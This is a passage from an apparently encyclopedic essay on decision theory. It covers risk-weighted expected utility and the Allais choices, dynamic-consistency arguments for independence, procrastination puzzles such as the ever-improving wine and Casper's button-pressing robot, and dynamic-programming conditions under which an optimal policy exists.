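REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. If r(p) is below p for every p between 0 and 1, the agent gives possible improvements less weight than their probability and so avoids risk.

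In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) describe Buchak's example, in which r(p) = p² and the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

| Option | Risk-weighted expected utility | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.11² = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 | 0.20 |

The risk-weighted agent prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B and D. The two agents treat ticket 100 differently. For the risk-weighted agent, cutting the chance of at least $1 million from 100 to 99 per cent lowers the gamble's value by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, while cutting it from 11 to 10 per cent lowers the value by only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. In both cases, the agent gains a 10 per cent chance of $5 million instead of $1 million, which adds 0.01. This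 gain is smaller than the first loss but larger than the second.

An agent with r(p) = p² values a gamble as an expected utility maximiser would value receiving the worse of two independent draws from it. This is because the probability that both draws reach a given level of utility is the square of the probability that a single draw does.

Buchak's theory still rules out some preferences. Because r always increases, improving any possible outcome makes a gamble better. The agent therefore satisfies a dominance condition: she never prefers a gamble that is less likely than the alternative to reach some levels of utility and no more likely to reach any. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that John Quiggin had published the same formula in 1982 as a description of how people behave, whereas Buchak offers it as a standard of rationality. Easwaran extends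 the formula to allow infinite weights, so an agent can give the worst possible outcome priority over all the others and still satisfy the dominance condition. Honda and Sun (2024) depart further from expected utility with a model that lets an agent use different utility functions for different lotteries, which allows violations of independence that some of the leading rival theories exclude.

Thoma and Weisberg doubt that Buchak's theory explains the Allais choices. The theory gives different answers depending on how finely we divide the outcomes. Take a gamble with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2. For an agent with squared weights, it is worth 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. A half chance each of 0 and 1 is worth 1/4 to this agent, so we might replace the two lower outcomes with a single outcome of utility 1/4. The gamble is then worth 4/9. Expected utility theory gives the same answer either way.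 Buchak therefore says that her theory applies only to final outcomes, which specify everything the agent cares about.

But $1 million is not a final outcome, since a life with an extra million can still go well or badly. Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lifetime utilities, with a standard deviation of 0.2. This spread is small enough that the agent is more than 99.9999 per cent confident that life without the million would be worse than the expected life with it. Yet option A is now worth about 0.887 and B about 0.900, so the agent prefers B to A, while still preferring D to C. With a standard deviation of 0.1, raising the exponent in r from 2 to 2.05 restores the Allais choices, but Thoma and Weisberg find so little uncertainty about life implausible. With a standard deviation of 0.2, they found no exponent that restores those choices.

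Buchak could reply that agents may decide for themselves how much of the future to include in a choice. Even if that reply fails, the objection shows only that squared chances, or similar weights, poorly explain why so many people choose A and D, and it gives no reason to think those choices are irrational.

### Averages in the long run

The argument from repeated gambles is no better at singling out expected utility. Thoma and Weisberg mention a bet that gives an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. An agent with squared weights, whose utility is proportional to money, rejects it because −100 + 0.25 × 399 = −0.25. Now suppose we offer two such bets together. The agent may lose $200, gain $199 or gain $598, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The package is worth

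−200 + (3/4)² × 399 + (1/4)² × 399 ≈ 49,

so the agent accepts it. A package of a hundred bets is worth about $88 per bet, and the figure approaches the ordinary average of $99.50 as the number grows. In the long run, then, a risk-weighted agent that considers its bets together values them almost as an expected utility maximiser would.

The two theories differ most on large gambles that an agent takes only once, such as B, where the long-run argument is weak.

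### Planning ahead

A stronger argument for independence comes from cases in which an agent learns part of the result before it chooses. Thoma adapts an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which the agent first learns whether the ticket is among 1–89 or 90–100. Tickets 1–89 pay $1 million in one version of the problem and nothing in the other. If the ticket is among 90–100, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

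In the version where tickets 1–89 pay $1 million, planning to take the certain million amounts to choosing A, and planning to take the gamble amounts to choosing B. In the other version, the same plans amount to choosing C and D. An agent with Allais preferences therefore wants to plan on the certain million in one version and the gamble in the other. But once the agent learns that its ticket is among 90–100, it faces the same choice in both versions. If it chooses the same way each time, it departs from one of its plans.

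Before the draw, the agent with squared weights prefers A, worth 1, to B, worth 0.9901. If it then learns that the ticket is among 90–100, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 and the certain million is still worth 1, so it now prefers to gamble, contrary to its plan for A. An agent that prefers the certain million at this stage departs from its plan for D instead.

The economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of case into a general argument in 1988. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, restates its three premises, which in plain words are:

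1. The agent has some acceptable way to behave in every finite decision tree whose chance events all have positive probability.
2. At each point of choice, the agent behaves as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
3. The outcomes the agent accepts depend only on which outcomes are available, and not on the shape of the tree.

The second premise implies that the agent treats the choice after tickets 90–100 the same way in both versions. The third implies that it would make the corresponding choices if it had to decide everything at the start. So if it has a strict preference between the certain million and the gamble, it must choose either A and C or B and D. Hammond proves that the three premises imply a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. If behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, the agent maximises expected utility.

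The premises exclude more than Allais preferences. In Hammond's 2022 version, a rational agent avoids outcomes it could have predicted it would regret. Hammond defines the agent as indifferent between two options if neither is regrettable when it must choose between them. Under this definition, Kay counts as indifferent between the beach holiday and the painting course, even though she cannot compare them. She is protected by the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, but this rule also violates the second premise, because it makes her choice depend on a part of the tree she has left behind.

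### Sophisticated and resolute agents

An agent that violates independence can give up either the second premise or the third. A *sophisticated* chooser gives up the third. It uses backward induction to predict what it will want later, and considers only plans it expects to carry out. The agent with squared weights foresees that it will gamble if the ticket is among 90–100, so it knows that going ahead means getting B. If someone offers it a guaranteed prize with utility 0.995 instead, it accepts, since B is worth only 0.9901 to it.

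*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) uses a tree of this form as a money pump. The agent accepts slightly less than $1 million even though it could have had the full million for certain by going ahead and refusing to gamble. The sophisticated chooser can answer that a plan it would not have carried out was never available, but it would still be better off if it could bind itself to that plan.

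A *resolute* chooser gives up the second premise. Edward McClennen, who defended this approach in 1990, thought an agent may adopt the best plan at the start and carry it out even when it would now prefer to do something else. A resolute agent with squared weights plans to take the certain million and does so, although by then it prefers the gamble. The pump fails because the agent gets A.

Foresight does not help in another of Gustafsson's cases. A coin toss decides whether the agent will choose between A and B or between C and D. In either case, the agent can have the option it prefers for a small fee or the other option for free. An agent with Allais preferences pays for A if the coin lands heads and for D if it lands tails. Before the toss, this plan gives it a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, less the fee. A plan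 to take B on heads and C on tails gives it exactly the same chances without the fee.

Like the money pump against circular preferences, this argument assumes that a preference survives some small enough cost and that rational preferences never force an agent to behave irrationally. It also assumes that a gamble is better than another if each of its outcomes is better than an equally likely outcome of the other, and that a rational agent does not follow one plan when it prefers another plan available at that point. Buchak cannot easily reject the assumption about better outcomes, since risk-weighted expected utility satisfies it. Predicting later choices does not help a sophisticated chooser, because there is only one choice after the toss. A resolute chooser can avoid the fee by taking B or C as planned, but must then act against its preference whichever way the coin lands.

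Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how strange this can be. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so drinking will gain you nothing. Most people would find it hard to form an intention that they expect to have no reason to carry out. A resolute person could form it and get the money, but would then have to drink the toxin. They could avoid acting against their preferences by changing them to fit the plan, but then they would have given up the preferences they started with.

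Thoma argues that Hammond's second and third premises rely on different standards. If we judge an agent by its preferences among the gambles still open to it, it is right to abandon the plan for A once it learns that the ticket is among 90–100. If we judge it by its preferences before the draw, it should keep to the plan. Anyone who requires both premises must explain why both standards apply to the same choice. Hill (2020) also disputes the argument, claiming that the usual formal definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken and that a better one does not conflict with alternatives to expected utility.

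Hammond claims less for the argument than many who use it. In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Hammond writes that such arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality", and presents them as a challenge to critics to explain how an agent should make a series of choices. Sophisticated and resolute choice both meet that challenge, but the sophisticated chooser may pay to avoid its own later choices, and the resolute chooser must sometimes do what it would rather not do. An expected utility maximiser avoids both problems in these examples, which is an advantage but does not prove that every other agent is irrational.

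The arguments also need stronger assumptions to establish the full independence axiom. Gustafsson can rule out a complete reversal of preference using only the assumptions about available plans and about rational preferences never forcing irrational behaviour. A rational agent that prefers X to Y would then never prefer Y to X once the same chance of Z is mixed into both, but it could become indifferent. These assumptions would therefore still allow the agent that values any positive chance of a prize as much as the prize itself.

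To exclude such an agent, Gustafsson makes X worse by so little that the agent still prefers it to Y. The mixture containing X was tied with the mixture containing Y and should now be slightly worse, so the agent's preference between the mixtures is the reverse of its preference between X and Y. This step assumes that preferences are transitive and that making one possible outcome worse always makes a gamble worse. The step fails if the agent cannot compare the two mixtures, so Gustafsson also has to assume completeness.

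Hammond's and Gustafsson's arguments are safest when the agent has finitely many options. Hammond considers only finite decision trees. Gustafsson suggests limiting the assumption about available plans to finite cases, because with infinitely many options even an expected utility maximiser may be unable to satisfy it. The agent with the button is an example, since no day is best for it.

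## Procrastination problems and the argument built on them

A procrastination problem is a choice between acting and waiting in which acting later is always better than acting now, but never acting is bad. Let V(t) be the expected utility of a policy of acting on day t. Two conditions define the problem:

V(t + 1) > V(t) for every t, and V(never) < V(1).

Together they leave the agent with no best option, because acting on any given day is worse than acting the day after, and never acting is worse than acting on the first day. Backward induction, which protected some agents from money pumps, cannot help because it starts from the agent's last choice, and this problem has none.

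### Wine, hell and charity

The early examples appeared in philosophy journals between 1983 and 1995. In the simplest, by John Pollock, an immortal has only one bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and must decide when to drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* describes the puzzle. The wine would always be better tomorrow, but if she keeps waiting she never tastes it. The owner has to be immortal because a mortal who knew the date of her death could open the bottle on her last day.

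Edward Gracely's version, published in 1988, adds a risk of losing and a penalty for waiting. Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) summarizes it as follows. Ms. C has died and gone to hell, where the devil offers her a single game of chance. If she wins she goes to heaven, and if she loses she stays in hell forever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today, 2/3 if she plays tomorrow and, in general, n/(n + 1) on day n. After a year it is 365/366, or about 0.997268, and waiting one more day would add only about 0.000007. But heaven is infinitely better than hell, so even this small increase seems infinitely valuable, while another day of torment is only finitely bad. By this reasoning Ms. C should always wait another day, so she never leaves. Gracely called that strategy "self-defeating".

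The infinite stakes make the devil's offer a poor test of expected utility theory. If heaven had infinite utility, playing today would have the same expected utility as playing tomorrow, because half of infinity is the same as two thirds of infinity. The theory would then give Ms. C no reason to wait.

If she instead puts any increase in her chance of escape ahead of any finite number of days in hell, her preferences violate the continuity axiom, because she prefers leaving tomorrow to any gamble that offers leaving today but carries even a tiny risk of staying forever. So no ordinary utility function represents her preferences.

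With finite stakes, the puzzle can have a straightforward answer. If an eternity in hell were only as bad as a million days there, Ms. C should play on day 999. Discounting the future can also give an answer. In *Gambling with the devil* (2003), a version the philosopher Chris Bertram posted online, the devil tosses one coin on the first day, two on the second and so on, and the player goes free if any coin lands heads. The chance of escape on day n is therefore 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. According to a response on the blog Agoraphilia (2003), someone who values each day at 99 per cent of the day before should play on day 6, however bad the torment is.

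Bertram's readers disagreed about when to play. One would have played on the first day, another after about five days and a third after thirty. A fourth would never play, because the offer at least leaves room for hope. One reader noted that economists usually assume that total utility has a finite limit, in which case there is a time to accept. Kieran Healy objected that this limit is arbitrary, because the only reason to impose it is to avoid the puzzle. The continuity axiom gives an independent reason to deny that hell is infinitely bad, but it does not eliminate procrastination problems, which also arise when every utility is finite.

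Cliff Landesman's *When to terminate a charitable trust?* (1995) gives an example with no supernatural element, in which a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total human welfare, must decide when a trust should spend its money. The fund earns compound interest, and there will still be people in need in the future, so spending the money later helps more people. At 5 per cent a year, for example, a fund would grow to about 131 times its original size in a century and about 17,000 times in two. Whatever date the utilitarian chooses, a later one would do more good, but a trust that never spends anything helps nobody.

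Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, call this a realistic variant of the puzzles about the wine and the devil. But it is realistic for a few centuries at most, because a government might seize the fund, investments might stop growing, or people might stop needing help. If the yearly risk of such an event eventually outweighs the yearly return, some date is best after all.

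### Buttons, coins and numbers

The computer scientist Stephen Casper collected several more versions in *Procrastination Paradoxes: the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, an August 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. Casper imagines a robot that doesn't discount the future and chooses each action based on how much utility it could still obtain afterwards.

In the basic version, the robot gets t units of utility if it presses a button at time t. At time 10, pressing would give it 10, but if it waits it could still get 11, 12 or any higher number, so it waits. It makes the same comparison at time 11 and at every later time, so it never presses the button and gets nothing. Casper calls this a procrastination trap.

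The robot ends up never pressing, which is the worst policy available. That policy has a utility of 0, whereas pressing at time 1 has a utility of 1. The robot would have ranked it last if it had compared complete policies. Instead, it values waiting by what it could get later rather than by what it will get, given its later choices.

The problem remains even when the reward is capped. Casper's second version is like the earlier button whose reward rises from 1/2 towards 1, but pressing at time t is worth 1 − (1/2)ᵗ. The benefit of waiting halves at each step, but waiting has no penalty, so any benefit is enough to justify it.

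Casper then adds a penalty for waiting. Suppose that the robot loses half a unit of utility with each wait and that pressing the button after t waits gives it t units. Its total after pressing is then t − t/2 = t/2, which is 50 after a hundred waits and 500 after a thousand. Waiting still looks better every time, so the robot never presses. It loses half a unit at every step, and its actual total falls without limit even though the utility it could obtain by pressing grows without limit.

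Another version replaces the button with a gamble. The robot starts with one unit of utility and can either take its winnings and leave or flip a fair coin. Heads triples the winnings, while tails ends the game and leaves the robot with nothing. If the robot has w units, flipping once more and then leaving gives it an even chance of 3w or nothing. The expected utility is 1.5w, so one more flip is always better than leaving now with w.

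A policy of stopping after n flips pays 3ⁿ if every flip lands heads, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ. Its expected utility is therefore

(1/2)ⁿ × 3ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ.

| Stop after | Chance of winning anything | Winnings if every flip lands heads | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 flips | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 flip | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 flips | 1/4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 5 flips | 1/32 | 243 | about 7.6 |
| 10 flips | 1/1,024 | 59,049 | about 57.7 |
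| 20 flips | 1/1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 | about 3,325 |
| Never | 0 | – | 0 |

A robot that never stops will eventually flip tails with probability 1 and lose everything, so its expected utility is 0, even though the expected utilities of the stopping policies grow without limit. Those large expected utilities come from larger and larger prizes that the robot is less and less likely to win, and a robot that never stops never collects any of them. It loses everything on its second flip on average, so it doesn't wait forever.

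In the simplest version, an all-powerful being asks the robot to name a number and gives it that much utility. This is the same problem as Meacham's offer of any whole number of dollars, and it doesn't involve time. A program that kept looking for a larger number before answering would never answer, but even a robot that could survey all the numbers at once would have no best answer. Casper compares the problem to asking for the largest number below 1.

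Casper also describes contests in which the player who holds out longer wins. Suppose two programs are playing rock-paper-scissors and each can read the other's code. Each can simulate its opponent, including the opponent's simulation of it, and so on. A program improves its chance of winning by going one level deeper than its opponent, so two programs that are both trying to win might never make a move. This case differs from the button because each program needs to go only one level deeper than its opponent. If either stopped at a fixed depth, the other could stop one level deeper.

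### Three separate problems

These puzzles combine different difficulties. One way to separate them is to ask what would happen if the agent could choose a policy at the start and be certain to carry it out.

This ability would not remove the difficulty when no option is best. The agent asked to name a number already makes a single choice, and whatever number it names, a larger one would have been better. Arntzenius and colleagues give a similar example in which God lets a person choose any finite lifespan. If a longer life is always better, there is no best choice, even if the utility of a life has an upper limit. The immortal wine owner would face the same difficulty if she had to write the drinking date on the bottle today.

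In other puzzles, a run of good choices has a disastrous limit. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and he accepts again. After n deals he has suffered n bad days and earned 2n good ones, which puts him n days ahead. But God repeats the offer every evening, and if the man always accepts, he spends eternity in Hell and never sees Heaven.

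If this man could commit himself to taking exactly a hundred deals, he would come out a hundred days ahead and might be content with that, even though a hundred and one would have been better. Without that ability, he will find the next deal on the hundredth evening as attractive as all the earlier ones. He is in trouble because he decides one evening at a time and his ever-better policies approach one that is far worse than any of them. The coin game has the same discontinuity at infinity, since its expected utilities rise as 1.5ⁿ while the policy of never stopping is worth nothing.

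The remaining difficulty is that an agent can wrongly trust its later self to act. Suppose that a button gives the agent one unit of utility the first time it is pressed, no matter when that happens. The agent gains nothing by waiting, but it is sure that it will press the button tomorrow, so it sees no need to press it today. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button, although its utility function gives it no reason to delay. If it had correctly predicted its own future behaviour, it would have pressed the button at once.

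Casper's robot makes a similar mistake when it values waiting for rewards it will never collect. With correct predictions, it could see that it was going to get nothing. But it would still have no best time to press, because in its case the reward really does keep rising.

Casper also mentions a choice between a button that gives one unit of utility at every step forever and a button that gives two. The second is obviously better, but both totals are infinite, so adding them up does not show this. This problem of comparing infinite totals would arise even for an agent that never procrastinated.

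### The argument against expected utility theory

Of these three difficulties, the absence of a best option poses the most direct challenge to expected utility theory. We can state the challenge as follows:

1. A rational agent must choose an option with maximal expected utility.
2. In a procrastination problem, every option has a lower expected utility than some other available option.
3. So, according to expected utility theory, no choice in a procrastination problem is rational.
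4. A sound theory of rational choice leaves at least one choice permissible in every decision problem.
5. So expected utility theory is unsound.

Line 3 follows from the first two premises, and the conclusion follows from lines 3 and 4. The button worth 1 − (1/2)ᵗ is the clearest case for premise 2. Never pressing it is worth 0, and pressing it at any fixed time is worse than pressing it at the next. If an agent lets chance decide when to press, every possible reward is below 1, so its expected utility is also below 1, and pressing at some late enough fixed time does better. The premise needs more care when utilities have no upper limit, because some random stopping rules then have infinite expected utility.

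The dispute is therefore about premises 1 and 4. A defender of the theory might require agents to maximise only when a maximum exists, or accept that some problems have no rational solution. Hammond's argument for the independence axiom used a weaker version of premise 4, under which there must be an acceptable way to behave in finite decision trees but not necessarily in infinite ones.

The argument challenges the maximisation claim, which is its first premise. It does not challenge the representation claim, because utility functions can accurately describe the preferences in these problems. It also does not depend on averaging. The wine puzzle involves no chance, so an agent that follows Buchak's risk-weighted theory ranks the drinking dates in the same order as an expected utility maximiser and has the same trouble choosing one. The same objection applies to any theory that forbids an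 option whenever a better one is available.

Pollock, who invented the wine puzzle, later used similar reasoning in *Against Optimality* to argue against a common approach to planning in artificial agents. He imagines an office robot that must copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first office is worth 10 and delivering it to the second is worth 9, so the first plan seems better. But if recharging the battery is worth 3, then delivering to the second office and recharging is worth 12, which beats the first plan. Delivering to the first office and recharging is better still, at 13. The robot can nearly always improve a plan by adding steps towards some unrelated goal. So if a plan is rational only when no competing plan is better, it will normally be irrational to adopt any plan. Pollock considers this absurd, which amounts to accepting premise 4, and concludes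 that rational agents need not choose the best plan.

Pollock considers the reply that the robot should compare only universal plans, which cover everything it might do for the rest of its existence and so have no room for extra steps. He answers that no real agent could construct one. A robot that can distinguish only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. This is a good reason to think the robot cannot find a best plan, but it doesn't show that none exists. In the wine example, even an agent that could compare every complete policy would find no best one. The wine is therefore a better example for the numbered argument than the office robot.

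Pollock's alternative still uses expected utility. The agent combines all the plans it has adopted into a master plan, which it revises whenever it finds a change that raises the plan's expected utility. According to the abstract of Pollock's *Plans And Decisions* (2005), decision-making is then a process that never terminates and has no precise target. That seems sensible for the office robot, which can deliver the document while it goes on improving its other plans. It works less well for the wine, because an owner who planned to drink the bottle next year would revise the plan if she later noticed that the year after would be better. If she kept noticing this in time, she would never drink it.

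Casper's conclusion is more modest than the numbered argument. He holds that these problems have no optimal procedure, because adding a little more delay to any stopping rule gives a better one. The agent has to stop at some point even though waiting one more step would have been better, and any choice of that point is partly arbitrary. Casper still thinks some rules are good, including some that stop at random.

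Casper sometimes describes the difficulty as computational, saying that the best policy's value is undefined and therefore impossible to compute. In the problem of naming a number, only the undefined value matters. A more powerful computer would not help, because there is no largest number to find. Casper credits the stronger claim, that procrastination problems count against utility functions in general, to a post by Abram Demski, who questions whether a rational agent's utility function has to be computable.

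## When a best policy exists

An agent choosing among finitely many options always has a best one if its preferences are complete and transitive. It can compare the first two options, keep one that is at least as good as the other, compare that with the third, and so on. The option it holds at the end is at least as good as every other. Procrastination problems therefore need infinitely many policies. Many problems with infinitely many policies still have a best one, and mathematicians know conditions that guarantee it.

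### Compact sets and sudden drops

The usual conditions for a best policy to exist are that the set of policies is compact and the utility function is upper semicontinuous. Both conditions depend on which policies count as close, and we can treat two policies as close if they agree for a long time from the start. "Press on day 1,000" is close to "never press" because both wait for the first 999 days, and "press on day 1,000,000" is even closer. So as the day of pressing gets later, the policies converge to "never press".

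A set of policies is compact if every infinite sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. The lotteries between Cardiff and Amsterdam that give Cardiff a chance below 1 do not form a compact set, because they approach a certain trip to Cardiff, which is not among them. A utility function is upper semicontinuous if utility never drops suddenly at a limit, though it may jump up. In symbols, whenever policies π₁, π₂, … converge to π,

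V(π) ≥ lim sup V(πₙ),

where lim sup is the highest value that the sequence approaches again and again.

These conditions are enough for a best policy to exist. Let S be the supremum of the policies' values, and take a sequence of policies whose values approach S. Compactness implies that a subsequence converges to a policy in the set, and upper semicontinuity implies that this policy has a value of at least S. No policy has a value above S, so this one is best. *Impatience and Accumulation* (1984), a paper on infinite programmes of consumption, uses similar reasoning to show that a compact set of programmes with a continuous utility function has both a best and a worst member.

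The button that pays 1 − (1/2)ᵗ on day t violates the second condition. Its policies, including never pressing, form a compact set. As the day of pressing gets later, the payoffs 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on approach 1, but the policies approach never pressing, which pays 0. Removing "never press" from the set would remove this drop in payoff, but the set would no longer be compact. No other notion of closeness can satisfy both conditions, because the theorem would then guarantee a best policy, and this button has none.

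A best policy can exist even when utility drops suddenly. If a button pays one unit no matter which day the agent presses it, utility falls from 1 to 0 at the limit, where the agent never presses it, but pressing on any day is best.

Compactness and continuity at each step do not prevent the value of a policy from dropping in the limit. *Goal problems in gambling theory* (Hill, 1999) describes a gambler who, on each turn, either stays put or picks a positive whole number n. Picking n reaches the goal with probability 1/2ⁿ, leads to ruin with probability 1/3ⁿ, and otherwise leaves the gambler in place. As n grows, the gambles approach staying put, so the choices on each turn form a compact set. Always picking 1 reaches the goal with probability 60 per cent. Always picking 10 raises this to about 98.3 per cent but takes about 1,000 turns on average, and always picking 20 raises it to about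 99.97 per cent but takes about a million. With larger and larger n, these policies approach staying put forever, which never reaches the goal.

In *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) add a condition that excludes such cases. They study problems such as getting an aircraft to its destination without a collision. Their theorem requires compact choices and smoothly varying effects, and also that the process end in finite time whatever policy the agent follows. We can put the button in this form by letting a press on day t succeed with probability 1 − (1/2)ᵗ and fail otherwise. The button problem then meets every condition except the last, which fails because an agent that never presses never finishes.

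### Planning one step at a time

Comparing complete policies is often impractical. Dynamic programming, a standard method for problems with many steps, instead gives each situation s an *attainable value* V*(s), the supremum of what the agent's policies could still earn from there. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = the supremum, over the available actions, of [immediate reward + expected V* of the next situation].

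On day t, an agent that has not yet pressed the button can press it or wait, so the equation becomes

V*(t) = max{1 − (1/2)ᵗ, V*(t + 1)}.

The attainable value is 1 on every day, because the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by pressing late enough. On day 10, pressing would give about 0.9990, while waiting keeps the attainable value at 1. An agent that always takes the action with the larger value in the equation therefore always waits, which is the procrastination trap that Casper described, even though no single choice reduces the attainable value.

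The equation also has false solutions. An attainable value of 50 on every day satisfies it, because the larger of 1 − (1/2)ᵗ and 50 is 50. Any constant of 1 or more works. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024) explains how to find the right solution, using a 1967 result by the statistician David Blackwell. If rewards are never negative and the agent has countably many actions, the true attainable values are the smallest nonnegative solution. We can find them by starting with 0 for every day and applying the equation repeatedly. After n rounds, the value for day t is 1 − (1/2)ᵗ⁺ⁿ⁻¹, which is what an agent could get with only n days left to press. This approaches 1 as n grows.

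Knowing the optimal values does not stop the agent from waiting. Yu (2014), in *On Convergence of Value Iteration for a Class of Total Cost Markov Decision Processes*, notes that without discounting, it is generally hard to find even a near-optimal policy from the optimal values. Value iteration, which computes the values by repeatedly updating an estimate, can also give the wrong values when it starts from 0 and the problem mixes costs and rewards, even with finitely many situations and actions.

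### Thrifty and equalizing policies

In their 1965 book on gambling, *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that a policy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty, meaning it never gives up attainable value, and equalizing, meaning it eventually collects that value. Step-by-step planning leaves out the second condition.

The proof in the lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) keeps a running total for an agent that follows a policy π. Each day, we add what the agent has earned so far to the attainable value of its current situation. The total starts at V*(s). Its expected value never rises, and it falls whenever the agent makes a choice that gives up attainable value. If Λ is the limit of this expected total, and V(π) is what the policy actually earns on average, then

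V*(s) ≥ Λ ≥ V(π).

The difference V*(s) − Λ is the value that the agent gives up through its choices, and a thrifty policy makes it zero. The difference Λ − V(π) is the value that the agent could still obtain but never does, and an equalizing policy makes it zero. A policy achieves the full attainable value only if both differences are zero.

For the button, the value given up, the value never collected and the value earned always add up to 1:

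| Policy | Value given up | Value never collected | Value earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press on day 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Press on day 5 | about 0.031 | 0 | about 0.969 |
| Press on day 10 | about 0.001 | 0 | about 0.999 |
| Never press | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every policy that presses the button on a fixed day is equalizing but not thrifty, while never pressing is thrifty but not equalizing. Choosing the day at random doesn't produce a policy that is both, so no policy is optimal.

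Karatzas and Sudderth (2010) write in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* that the theorem holds "in great generality". In some problems, every policy is equalizing, so a policy only has to be thrifty to be optimal. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) gives an example in which one player controls a random process and another decides when to stop it. Every policy is also equalizing in any problem with a fixed last day, because nothing remains to collect afterwards. This is why backward induction, which chooses a thrifty action at each step, finds an optimal policy in a finite problem but can fail in an endless one.

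### Policies that come close

An agent with no optimal policy may still have near-optimal ones. Pressing the button on day 10 earns 1 − 1/1,024, which is within 0.001 of the supremum, and pressing on day 20 comes within a millionth. In general, pressing on day t is within ε of the supremum whenever (1/2)ᵗ ≤ ε.

For any ε > 0, every problem with a finite supremum S has a policy whose value is within ε of S. Otherwise S − ε would be a smaller upper bound on the values, and S would not be the supremum. The coin game worth 1.5ⁿ has no near-optimal policy in this sense, because its values have no upper bound. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, extended the theory to near-optimal policies, which Dubins and Savage had not considered. In terms of the running total, a policy is within ε of the supremum when the value it gives up and the value it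 never collects add up to at most ε.

It matters how we measure "close". In an example of Blackwell's that Peerzada describes, a player at stage n can collect 2ⁿ − 1 dollars and finish, or take an even chance of moving to stage n + 1 or losing everything. Taking k more gambles and then collecting has an expected value of

(2ⁿ⁺ᵏ − 1)/2ᵏ = 2ⁿ − (1/2)ᵏ.

One more gamble is always slightly better, the supremum is 2ⁿ, and a player who never collects gets nothing.

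A player who decides to stop as soon as the payment is within 50 cents of the attainable value will never stop, because the payment is exactly one dollar short at every stage. If the player instead stops as soon as the payment is at least 99 per cent of the attainable value, that happens at stage 7, where the player can collect $127 out of an attainable $128. Starting from stage 1, this rule has an expected value of 127/64, or about $1.98, while the supremum is $2.

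The percentage rule is a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current situation. Blackwell's game has no stationary policy that comes within 50 cents of the supremum from every stage, because a policy that never collects earns nothing, and one that collects at some stage is a dollar short when the player starts there. But Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that in problems with countably many situations, nonnegative rewards and finite suprema, for any fraction below 1, some stationary policy secures at least that fraction of the supremum from every starting point. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, proved a similar result for more general sets of situations, allowing exceptions on a set of starting points with probability zero.

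Not every problem allows such simple rules. Hill describes a gambler who wants to return to a goal infinitely often and can choose any risk of ruin above zero on each turn. With a fixed risk, however small, the gambler is certain to be ruined eventually. But if the risk starts at 1/1,000 and halves each turn, the total chance of ruin is less than 1/500. Following this policy requires knowing how many turns have passed.

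Memory can't produce an optimal policy for the button, though. *On Stationary Policies* (Orkin, 1974) cites a result of Blackwell's that if a problem has nonnegative rewards, countably many situations, and an optimal policy, then it also has a stationary optimal policy. We can count the date as part of the situation, so the only stationary policies we need to check are pressing on some particular day and never pressing. None of these is optimal, so a more complicated policy can't be optimal either.

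### Discounting

An agent that discounts the future gives later rewards less weight. With exponential discounting, it multiplies a reward on day t by δᵗ, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.99, a reward loses 1 per cent of its weight with each day of delay.

Suppose the payoff for pressing the button on day t is t. Its discounted value is t × 0.99ᵗ, and waiting from day t to day t + 1 multiplies this by 0.99 × (t + 1)/t. The multiplier is above 1 before day 99, exactly 1 on day 99 and below 1 afterwards, so the best days to press are 99 and 100, each worth about 36.6. If the payoff is 1.02ᵗ instead, its discounted value is (1.02 × 0.99)ᵗ = 1.0098ᵗ, which still rises every day.

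| Payoff on day t | Discounted value | Best day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − (1/2)ᵗ | At most about 0.927 | 6 |
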